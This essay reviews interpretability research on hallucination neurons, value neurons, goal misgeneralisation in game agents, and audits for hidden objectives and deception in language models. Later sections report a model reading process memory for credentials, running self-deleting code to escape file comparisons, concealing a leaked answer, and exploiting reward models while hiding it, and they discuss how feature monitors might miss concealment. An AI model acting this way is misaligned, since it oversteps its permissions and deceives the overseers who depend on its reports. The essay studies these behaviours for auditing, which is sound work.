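Even good transfer doesn't show that the chosen neurons are the only ones that matter. Cavus and colleagues selected one set of neurons on web questions and another on biomedical questions, and the two sets had no neurons in common. Yet the probe trained on web questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical ones, so separate sets of neurons can evidently carry much the same information.

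An alarm built on that probe would need a threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account. With the threshold it had learned from web questions, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was just 54 per cent on biomedical questions. An auditor would have to set a new threshold for each kind of question, using answers already known to be right or wrong.

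### What silencing the hallucination neurons does

Cavus and colleagues silenced nine H-Neurons in Gemma and measured its accuracy on 500 trivia questions, repeating the test with five random seeds. Accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472. Silencing random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 0.482, so the additional effect of silencing H-Neurons was only about one percentage point. The researchers report that the drop was significant (p < 0.001) and larger than the random baseline. But their significance test compared the model with silenced H-Neurons to the intact model, not to the one with silenced random neurons.

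Silencing these neurons made correct answers rarer, which is also puzzling if they cause false answers. Doubling their activity lowered accuracy too, to 0.490, and both changes lowered accuracy in the medical model. These results look more like a slight general disturbance than control over hallucination, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check for damage to the model's general abilities. Their set may also have included neurons associated with correct answers, because they kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, not just those with positive weights. Refusals also counted as wrong, so a model that admitted ignorance instead of guessing would not have gained any accuracy.

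Vaddi and Vaddi found that neither silencing H-Neurons nor tripling their activity significantly changed the rate of wrong answers in three models. Silencing changed the rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling changed it by even less. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the neurons as diagnostic markers with too little influence to change the behaviour.

However, neither group repeated the tests in which Gao and colleagues found an effect, which covered false premises, misleading text, doubtful users and harmful requests. H-Neurons might influence how readily a model goes along with a user without much affecting its accuracy on trivia. So far, there is good evidence that they predict factual errors but weak evidence that they cause them, and most of the evidence suggests that other neurons are also involved.

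### Neurons that predict success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models. The names come from neuroscience, where dopamine neurons signal whether a reward is better or worse than expected. In the paper, a "neuron" is a single coordinate of the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on.

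*Value* here means the expected reward, and the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The value of a half-finished solution is therefore the predicted chance that it will end in a correct answer. Xu and colleagues trained a small network as a probe to estimate this from the activity of one layer. At the end of an answer, the estimate V should match the reward. At every earlier step, it should match the estimate one step later. Training reduces the squares of these errors:

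final step: δ = reward − V(now)

earlier steps: δ = γV(next) − V(now)

where γ is a number just below 1. If V rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when the model finds the key to a problem, δ is about 0.5. Neuroscientists call δ the *reward prediction error*.

Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates by the sum of the absolute weights connecting each one to the probe. They removed the lowest-ranked coordinates and checked how well the rest predicted success from the question alone. The prediction hardly changed even when they had removed 99 per cent, and they named the remaining coordinates value neurons. To find dopamine neurons, the revised paper applies the same ranking method to a second probe, which predicts δ from one paragraph of reasoning to the next.

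Value neurons predict success only moderately well before the model starts to answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, their average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe that used the whole layer. Question length alone gave 0.62 and did better than the value neurons in one of the models. The value neurons' figure may be slightly inflated, because Xu and colleagues report it at the pruning level that worked best. These neurons may partly track how hard a question looks. Once an answer is complete, the AUROC is mostly above 0.8.

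When the dopamine probe was used to choose the best of four candidate next steps in mathematics problems, three models solved 72 per cent of the problems on average, compared with 67 per cent for the best alternative method. This is evidence that the probe predicts which steps will succeed, but not that the models use the signal.

Value neurons found with different datasets overlapped much more than random sets would. For the top 1 per cent of coordinates, one pair of datasets had an overlap above 0.6, compared with about 0.005 for random sets. But random sets may be too weak a baseline, because the published settings list a single random seed for training the probes. If that seed also fixed their starting weights, two probes would begin with identical rankings, and some overlap could remain after training even if the labels were meaningless. Training probes with the same seed on shuffled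 labels would measure this remaining overlap.

### Zeroing 1 per cent of a layer

Xu and colleagues silenced value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which normally solves 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They set the top 1 per cent of these neurons to zero in one early layer at a time, for four layers. Accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent on average, and to 1.2 per cent in the worst case. Zeroing a random 1 per cent left it at 74.6 per cent. Silencing value neurons had a far larger effect than any reported for H-Neurons.

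It doesn't follow that the model needs its estimate of success to reason, because some coordinates of the residual stream are unusually active on almost every input, and zeroing them can damage a model whatever information they carry. (In AlexNet, too, silencing the units that were both selective and very active did the most harm.) If the value neurons are among these coordinates, random coordinates are too weak a control, because most of them are much less active.

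In the revised paper, Xu and colleagues add stronger controls by zeroing, in one layer, coordinates that earlier research had singled out for unusually large activity or influence. Zeroing the most damaging of these, known as "rogue dimensions", lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9 percentage points, compared with 38 for value neurons. This makes large activity a less likely explanation for the damage from zeroing value neurons, though the test covers only coordinates already known to be unusual. A closer control would match each value neuron with another coordinate of similar typical activity and include the layers where the damage was greatest.

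Another control, on factual recall, tests whether the result is specific to reward-related information or holds for any information a probe can find. Xu and colleagues conclude from their interventions that value neurons are "specifically tied to reward signals", but their results on other tasks suggest that the damage is broad, though uneven. In the layer with the stronger controls, zeroing value neurons lowered accuracy by 40 points on school mathematics problems and by 16 points on multiple-choice science questions. The multiple-choice drop may be smaller partly because a model can still guess some answers correctly.

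Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary. They list two possible remaining problems: the probes may be unstable when the model generates new answers, and the selected coordinates may have large activity. They also thank Nell Watson for a preregistered independent replication that improved their understanding of the results.

A more informative experiment would change the estimate instead of destroying the coordinates. If raising the estimate made the model commit to an answer sooner, and lowering it made the model check its work or try another method, that would suggest the model uses it. Xu and colleagues name this kind of steering as a next step. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, shifting neurons revealed more than zeroing them.

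### A prediction of reward is not a desire for it

The word "value" implies more than the method supports. The probe learns from researchers' labels of whether an answer was correct. If the labels instead recorded whether an answer was longer than 200 words, the same method would search for coordinates that predict length, but finding them would not show that the model values long answers. Similarly, a model can accurately predict whether a grader will accept its answer without acting in order to be accepted.

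Unlike the disputed action-value neurons in the striatum, a value neuron gives one estimate for the model's whole situation, not one for each available choice. Even a perfect estimate would not show what the model is trying to achieve, because that depends on how it acts when aims conflict. In the revised paper, Xu and colleagues limit the comparison with the brain to similar computational roles and claim no biological correspondence.

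They also hypothesise that a mismatch between a model's internal estimate and its behaviour might reveal that the model is behaving differently because it is being evaluated. A monitor built on this idea would need to determine whether a low estimate means that the question is hard for the model or that the model is about to give a wrong answer on purpose. Labels that record only whether the answer was correct do not distinguish the two.

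## Agents whose goals the experimenters know

Value neurons may predict whether a language model will succeed, but they don't identify its goal. Claims about goals are easier to test on agents whose training objective researchers chose, because the researchers know what the agent was rewarded for and can observe how it behaves in new situations.

### One unit and two possible goals

Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which the cheese is always in the top-right corner. It sees the whole maze from above and gets a reward when it reaches the cheese. A researcher ranks its units and finds one whose activity always marks the square with the cheese. This suggests that the agent seeks cheese, but the unit might be marking the corner instead. Even if it marks the cheese, the agent might head for the corner whether or not the cheese is there.

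Watching the agent in more mazes of the same kind doesn't settle the question. By Bayes' rule, each route changes the odds between the two goals like this:

new odds = old odds × P(route if it seeks cheese) / P(route if it seeks the corner)

The best route to the cheese is also the best route to the corner, so an agent seeking either one is equally likely to take it, and observing even a million mazes would not change the odds between the two goals. The unit's activity adds little evidence, because an agent that seeks the corner could use the cheese as a landmark.

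The researcher can learn more by moving the cheese to the bottom left and checking whether the unit's activity moves too. The activity shows what the unit tracks, and the route shows what the agent pursues. These can differ, since the unit might follow the cheese perfectly while the agent walks to a different corner.

The researcher can also leave the cheese in place and edit the unit so that it marks an empty square. If the agent walks to that square, the unit influences its route. But this result doesn't show whether the edit changed what the agent is seeking or only where it detects cheese.

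### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents like this one for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* when it keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The paper's agents are small and old by current standards, but its experiments are still among the clearest demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation.

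In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still dodging enemies on the way. Maze agents trained with cheese in the top-right corner still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another maze agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It had therefore learned to follow colour more than shape, which its behaviour in training could not have revealed.

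Another agent got rewards only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Finding a unit that tracks keys would not distinguish this agent from one that wants keys only to open chests.

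Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Two agents can therefore behave much the same on ordinary levels and still have different goals.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the agent's actions with its estimates of future reward. Their training method produces an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which makes the estimates. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. One might conclude from these estimates that the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end.

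The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The estimate helps to train the actor, but the trained actor doesn't use it to choose moves. So a value signal can be real, and can even have shaped the agent's behaviour, without showing what the agent now pursues.

### Editing the cheese channels

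Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They first tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent's choice depends on the maze, so neither "seeks cheese" nor "seeks the corner" describes it.

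They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Each of its 128 channels is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and picked 11 whose activity marked the position of the cheese.

The researchers tested these channels by replacing the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the route, mostly but not only through the position of the cheese.

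A second test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and included 11 random channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Swapping the cheese channels had about twice the effect of swapping random ones when the cheese's position varied, but 70 per cent of that effect remained when the position stayed the same. The changes are small partly because most squares offer only one sensible move. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have picked channels that generally affect the agent's actions more than others do. Random channels with a similar overall influence would have been a better control.

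Their most striking experiment changed a single number. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n steps on the direct route to the target and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which is a typical probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures sound higher than they are. At 0.695 per step, the agent has less than a 3 per cent chance of completing a ten-step route without a deviation, though it may recover from a wrong turn.

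Putting the cheese itself on the target square steered the agent there better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that other parts of the network also track the cheese. An auditor who silenced the 11 channels could not assume that the agent had stopped tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. I think their results support a more modest claim, that the channels encode the cheese's location. The researchers calculated the difference between the layer's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect on how often the agent went to the cheese, though one might have expected an increase. The agent also sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Knowing that the channels encode a location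 doesn't explain why the agent goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another, which someone worried about its goals would want to know.

### Labelled neurons in other game-playing agents

The maze study tested a selected set of units in new situations and with direct edits. Studies of other game-playing agents have often omitted one or both of these steps. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, labelled neurons in one agent that plays blackjack and another that lands a simulated spacecraft. Both networks had three layers of 64 neurons. The researchers chose this size because wider networks solved the task equally well but had neurons that were harder to describe. They had therefore selected for interpretability before examining any neurons, and their results may not hold for the wider networks.

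They analysed neurons in the second-to-last layer that were active in at least 5 per cent of states. For each one, a search found the logical formula that best matched the states in which the neuron was active. The score was

(states where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (states where either holds)

One neuron in the landing agent scored 0.984 for "left leg and right leg on the ground", a convincing label. Another scored 0.999 for a longer formula, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a "high-energy" state, with the craft high up or moving fast sideways. But the formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the craft is drifting slowly sideways, so it covers much of an ordinary descent. The score doesn't penalise a formula for being this broad. For example, a neuron active in 95 per cent of states would score 0.95 for a formula that is always true.

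Jiang and colleagues tested whether the neurons explained the agent's decisions by changing the game rather than the neurons. In blackjack, they changed a hand worth 20 to one worth 14. A neuron for high hands switched off, and the agent took another card instead of sticking. They give two more such examples from blackjack and one from the landing task. But any competent player would make the same switch, and changing the hand also affects every other neuron that depends on it, so these tests can't show that the labelled neuron caused the agent to change its decision.

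The agent's score for each action is a weighted sum of the activity in this layer. The neuron had an activity of 2.04, with a weight of 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for taking a card, so it raised the score for sticking by 2.04 × (0.37 − 0.16), or about 0.43, more than the score for taking a card. Silencing it would change the decision only if the two scores were less than 0.43 apart. Jiang and colleagues report neither the gap between the scores nor the share of decisions that their labelled neurons explain.

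Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that sorts nine coloured shapes into four buckets. In each episode, one of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts which shape. The agent has to work out the rule, and its only feedback is whether each move was accepted. It usually begins with a move that fits one rule, and switches to the other rule if that move fails.

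The researchers trained an SAE on the agent's activity just before each decision, then selected features by precision. A feature counted as selective for "bucket 1", for example, if the agent chose bucket 1 in at least 80 per cent of the decisions on which the feature was active. For the average shape or bucket, at least one of its selected features was active on 89 per cent of the decisions that involved it. But when at least one of those features was active, the decision involved that shape or bucket only 62 per cent of the time. For buckets alone, the figures were 100 and 51 per cent.

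Features that are each 80 per cent precise can do this badly together when they are right about the same decisions but wrong about different ones. Suppose five features are each active on ten decisions, and all are right on the same eight but each is wrong on a different two. Together they cover 8 + 5 × 2 = 18 decisions, and the label is right for 8 of those, or 44 per cent. An auditor who combines many precise detectors into one alarm will have the same problem.

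One feature was active when the agent started an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as testing a hypothesis about the rule. It could also be a fixed opening move, followed by a fixed response to rejection. They didn't edit any features, so they can't say how much of the agent's behaviour depends on them. The SAE was also trained partly to predict the agent's actions, so it is less surprising that some features match those actions. Tan and colleagues describe the evidence from the agent's play as qualitative and limit their conclusions to this two-rule game.

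Some researchers think single neurons are the wrong level of analysis. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) penalised long connections while training small agents to move around a grid. The networks separated into groups of neurons, each controlling movement along one axis, and the researchers checked these roles by changing the networks' weights. The penalty somewhat reduced the agents' success. Such groups may be easier to understand than single neurons, but identifying the group that controls left and right movement helps explain how the agent moves without showing where it is trying to go.

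### What a claim about goals requires

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) proposes a useful distinction between the form of a goal and its meaning. The form is whatever represents the goal inside the agent, such as a number assigned to each outcome. The meaning is the agent's preferences among ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every outcome's utility and then adding 3, for example, changes the numbers but not the preferences.

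Two agents with the same goal can have quite different internal activity. Suppose one maze agent gets a reward only for reaching the cheese. A second agent gets that reward too, plus one point for each step towards the cheese and minus one for each step away from it. If it starts ten steps from the cheese, it gets ten extra points on any route that reaches it, because it regains any points it loses on a detour. The extra points therefore don't change which of those routes is best. But a unit that tracks reward would be active all along the route in the second agent and only at the end in the first. Someone comparing the two units might wrongly conclude that the agents had different goals.

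Conversely, agents with different goals can contain the same unit. A unit that marks the cheese would be useful to an agent that seeks cheese, one that avoids it and one that uses it to find the corner. These agents differ in how the rest of the network uses the unit, and the difference shows in what they do when the cheese moves.

Neuroscientists have a related disagreement about whether the brain computes a value for each option. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Hayden and Niv argued that it may not do so by default. Many neurons' activity rises and falls with value, but this could happen for other reasons if the animal learns directly which action to take. Shin and colleagues' recordings from rats are partial evidence against this view, because many neurons followed the sum of two action values, which a record of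 only the animal's preferred action would not explain. The CoinRun agent had a value signal but chose its actions without it, which suggests that both sides could be right about the same agent.

A claim about goals therefore needs evidence from situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a standard test from animal research, in which a rat learns to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, this is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, it may only have a habit. Another test is whether behaviour changes in response to new information. A runner who wants to avoid injury will start stretching after learning that it helps, whereas a habit doesn't adjust in this way.

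Langosco and colleagues turn the same idea into a definition that doesn't refer to units. They compare how probable an agent's route would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following simple fixed rules. In a small grid world, one agent kept going to where the goal had been during training. Its route was about eight million times more probable under the reward assumption than under the fixed-rules one, so the method classified it as competent with the wrong goal. A second agent got stuck when it started from a new place, and its route was about 20 times less probable under the reward assumption. The researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

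Behavioural tests can miss problems too, because nobody can try every situation and an agent that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. A maze agent can't do this, but a language model might, which is the best reason to examine a language model's internals.

### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the models that score its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded.

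Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt to automate the task. An AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved it 13 per cent of the time. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to solving the task. Anthropic had used the same task to develop the investigator, so it may succeed less often on a new one.

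This is strong evidence for unit-level work, partly because of how the investigators used the units. In one example, the tools led an investigator to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which would have been hard to guess without the units. The investigator then confirmed the suspicion by talking to the model. Selecting the most striking units does little harm in such a procedure, because a misleading unit wastes only the time it takes to check.

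In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on documents describing about 50 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws but held five back. The finished model exploited those five as well. A claim about a model's goals needs this kind of evidence, because a model that had only learned separate habits would not have exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded.

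The replication also shows that behavioural tests can miss a model's objective. After training to resist questioning, the model almost never revealed its objective, even to automated questioners that knew it. So the researchers turned to a public SAE trained on the original Llama model. They ranked the SAE's features by total activity at the start of the model's replies and examined the top 20. One was active where the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a film or adding a decimal place, and also on the documents that described the flaws.

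It is less clear whether an auditor would have noticed this feature. The researchers knew the objective when they picked it from the 20. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so a label based on that text would not have mentioned reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the objective. The SAE in the original audit had an advantage because its training included the model's own activity and data.

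SAE features did less well in a larger comparison. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and could submit ten guesses per attempt. It identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with chat alone, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text. SAE features helped little with any type of model.

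SAE features did help in one case. In 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, the investigator discovered that a model was biased against AI regulation. With SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 of 16. This difference would have a p-value of about 0.02 if the model had been chosen beforehand, but the researchers highlighted this case from among 56 models, and it was one of the 12 they had used to develop their tools. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

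The SAE tool in *AuditBench* also selects for interpretability. It lists the 50 most active features at each token, and a language model then discards the tokens whose features don't share a clear theme. The researchers assume that the discarded tokens are mostly noise, and without some filter the output would be too long to use. Some of the failures had a different cause, though. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about code and never found the cheating. A better investigator might have learned more from the same features.

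How researchers hide a behaviour also affects how easily internal tools can find it. *AuditBench* included models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and models that had learned it from examples. With the milder of two kinds of training against confession, tools that read or change a model's activity raised the investigator's success rate from 40 to 47 per cent for the first group and made almost no difference for the second. With the stricter kind, the tools slightly lowered that rate for both groups. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that some models in its first draft were trained only on material related to the secret, which biased their activity towards it and made internal methods work unrealistically well. Adding ordinary conversations to the training corrected this.

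In the final version, internal methods still beat a baseline that used only the models' inputs and outputs. Lists of tokens read from the activity helped more than descriptions of SAE features. The methods worked less well when someone asked for the secret directly, because the model could refuse without using the secret, and its activity then often contained no trace of it. So if an auditor asks a model directly about a hidden goal and no relevant feature activates during the refusal, the auditor has learned very little about whether the model has one.

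## Labelled features in safety audits of frontier models

In the hidden-objective experiments, researchers could check an auditor's answer because they had planted the objective themselves. Auditors of a new frontier model have no known answer to check against. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how the company searched for deception and other misconduct in the model, which it considered too capable for general release. SAE features were one of the main tools in this search. The company studied transcripts from training and from employees' use of the model, and its analyses covered early versions that may have behaved differently from the final one.

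### From contrasting prompts to flagged transcripts

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The company listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. An automated pipeline then wrote pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, which Anthropic used to find the matching features. For deception, one text might describe an agent that hides a mistake, and the other an otherwise similar agent that reports it.

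Contrasting pairs exclude irrelevant features only if they are equally active on both texts, as a feature for software bugs would be. If most of the deceptive texts contain words such as "secretly", the best match could be a feature for those words. Anthropic also added features that had stood out when its researchers read individual transcripts. Counting these features' activity in those transcripts as evidence would use the same data to select the features and to test them.

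During *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic removed clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about a liar. People read the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

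Because the threshold is a percentile, each feature will flag about 1 per cent of transcripts like those in the calibration set, even if none of them contains misconduct. With 50 features that vary independently, about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of transcripts without misconduct would get at least one flag. A longer transcript gives a feature more chances to exceed the threshold. One ten times the usual length would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of a flag from a single feature, if its parts were independent. Anthropic gives neither the number of features nor a correction for length, so a flag is best understood as a reason to read a transcript, which is how Anthropic used it.

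The published examples vary in how much they depend on the labels. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active when the model, lacking a tool for running system commands, opened an application finder and ran them from there. Readers can see what the model did from these two transcripts without relying on the feature labels.

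In a third example, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered this. Anthropic accepts that emptying the files was a valid solution, but worries that rewarding the model for something it internally represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. That concern depends entirely on the label, because the episode is harmless if the feature also responds to awkward workarounds.

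### When amplifying a feature suppresses the action

The most instructive steering result comes from a session in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model had no signing credentials and said so. After the user replied that it had managed before, the model searched the machine for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

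Amplifying this feature led to much less credential hunting, though one might expect more. When Anthropic added the feature's direction to the model's activity at every token, the model increasingly stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Turning the feature down also reduced the hunting, but without refusals. The model didn't consider reading the memory and continued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic reports that in some other settings, for which it shows no data, moderate amplification increased misconduct and strong amplification reduced it.

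Anthropic's explanation is that such features play a dual role. They represent the forbidden action, which makes the model more likely to think of it, and they also carry a negative connotation, which at high levels triggers refusal. The chance of misconduct is then a product:

P(acts) = P(considers the action) × P(doesn't refuse, having considered it)

Suppose that at low activation the model considers the action in 20 per cent of cases and refuses in 10 per cent of those, so it acts in 18 per cent of all cases. At medium activation the figures might be 60 and 30 per cent, so it acts in 42 per cent of cases. At high activation they might be 80 and 90 per cent, so it acts in only 8 per cent. A researcher who steered at just one strength could conclude that the feature promotes misconduct or that it prevents it, depending on the strength chosen.

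A highly active "transgressive action" feature is therefore poor evidence of intent, because the model may be about to break a rule or about to refuse to. The feature can still be useful to a monitor, since both kinds of transcript may be worth reading. But the monitor can't tell them apart using the label alone or a steering test that shows only that the feature affects behavior. It is also unclear how far the steering result applies to the feature's ordinary activity, because steering changes every token, while ordinary activity rises on particular tokens. In the original session, the model went ahead with the action even though the feature reached its peak.

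The evidence for the negative connotation is suggestive. Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its *emotion vectors*, directions it had extracted from the model's activity on stories about characters feeling particular emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". These ten probably resemble one another, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent matches would be. The top three each had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, which means that any one of them accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length. The refusals are better evidence, because the general disruption that strong steering can cause would not obviously make the model describe the task as unsafe.

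Anthropic does not describe a random-direction control for this experiment. It did use control vectors in a study of whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers suppressed three vectors made from contrasting prompts, such as prompts in which an agent does or doesn't recognise that it is being tested. For comparison, they suppressed vectors made from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the test-related vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Suppressing the irrelevant vectors had smaller or non-significant effects. The result is well controlled, but it concerns vectors built from prompts rather than labelled SAE features.

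In another experiment, Anthropic cut real programming sessions off just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and then steered the model as it continued. The researchers tried a large set of emotion vectors, *persona vectors* (directions for character traits) and SAE features whose labels looked relevant. Vectors for calm, positive emotions reliably made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions and for traits such as caution and perfectionism reliably made them rarer. The researchers describe no group of SAE features with reliable effects.

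Even a feature that passes a steering test may not keep the same effect. Anthropic found that individual features' effects often changed during post-training, and found no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity shifted then. Anyone monitoring features throughout training would have to repeat the steering tests as the model changes.

### Two cover-ups and two explanations

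In the two most worrying episodes in the April card, the model did something forbidden and then obscured it. In one, it lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. However, features for strategic manipulation and for concealed actions were active as it wrote and ran these steps.

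In the other case, the model was told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search accidentally returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for rationalising theft were active.

Anthropic also used an *activation verbaliser*, a version of the model trained to describe the activity at one token in words. For the first episode, its output included "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details, but treats a theme that recurs across many tokens as solid evidence that the model represents that theme.

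Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, noticed that the card doesn't report emotion vectors for these two episodes. The card also reports no SAE features for another group of episodes, in which a "desperation" vector rose as the model kept failing at a task and fell once the model found a way to cheat. Peiris argues that the published results fit two hypotheses. One is that the model has *functional emotions*, internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. The other is that it represents *situational contexts*, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Under the second hypothesis, emotion vectors would pick up part of this structure because people describe situations in emotional language.

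Peiris favours the situational account. "Paranoid" is an emotional state and "perfectionist" is a character trait, yet steering with either made destructive actions rarer, which makes sense if both put the model in a context that calls for care. Negative emotions also seemed protective in the destructive sessions, but desperation came before cheating in the other sessions. In earlier work on another Claude model, steering towards desperation increased cheating without any sign of desperation in the text.

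Another of Peiris's examples is weaker. While working on a problem that had no proof, the model produced an incorrect one, and vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as it presented the result. Peiris considers this inconsistent with functional emotions because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The situational account can also fit most results, because one can usually describe a suitable context after seeing how the model behaved. Peiris makes the same complaint about explanations based on emotion.

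Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to the two cover-ups. If the vectors' activations stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the structure that matters for safety lies outside the space that the emotion vectors cover. If they rise and fall with the concealment features, the emotional account could still be right. The first cover-up is especially suitable for this test because the verbaliser described excitement while the model was building the exploit and purely strategic thinking while the model was hiding it. A simpler check, which needs no new experiment, is to compute how similar the concealment features are to the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for "unsafe and risky code".

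The answer matters to anyone who monitors a model with emotion vectors. Each vector measures activity along one direction, so a change at right angles to all of them leaves every reading the same. If concealment is such a change, a monitor for desperation or anger would miss a cover-up. However, flat readings would support this only if the concealment features track concealment, and both episodes come from one model. Peiris acknowledges that identifying which representations drive the behaviour would also require interventions.

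### Lies that the deception features missed

Concealment features were active in Anthropic's two cover-up examples, but DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *The Secret Agenda* lies told while most deception features were inactive. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a hostile faction and wins if the others elect them. Each language model received the role of secret leader, a transcript of five invented rounds, and a direct question from the other players about its loyalty. It could either lie or admit its role and probably lose.

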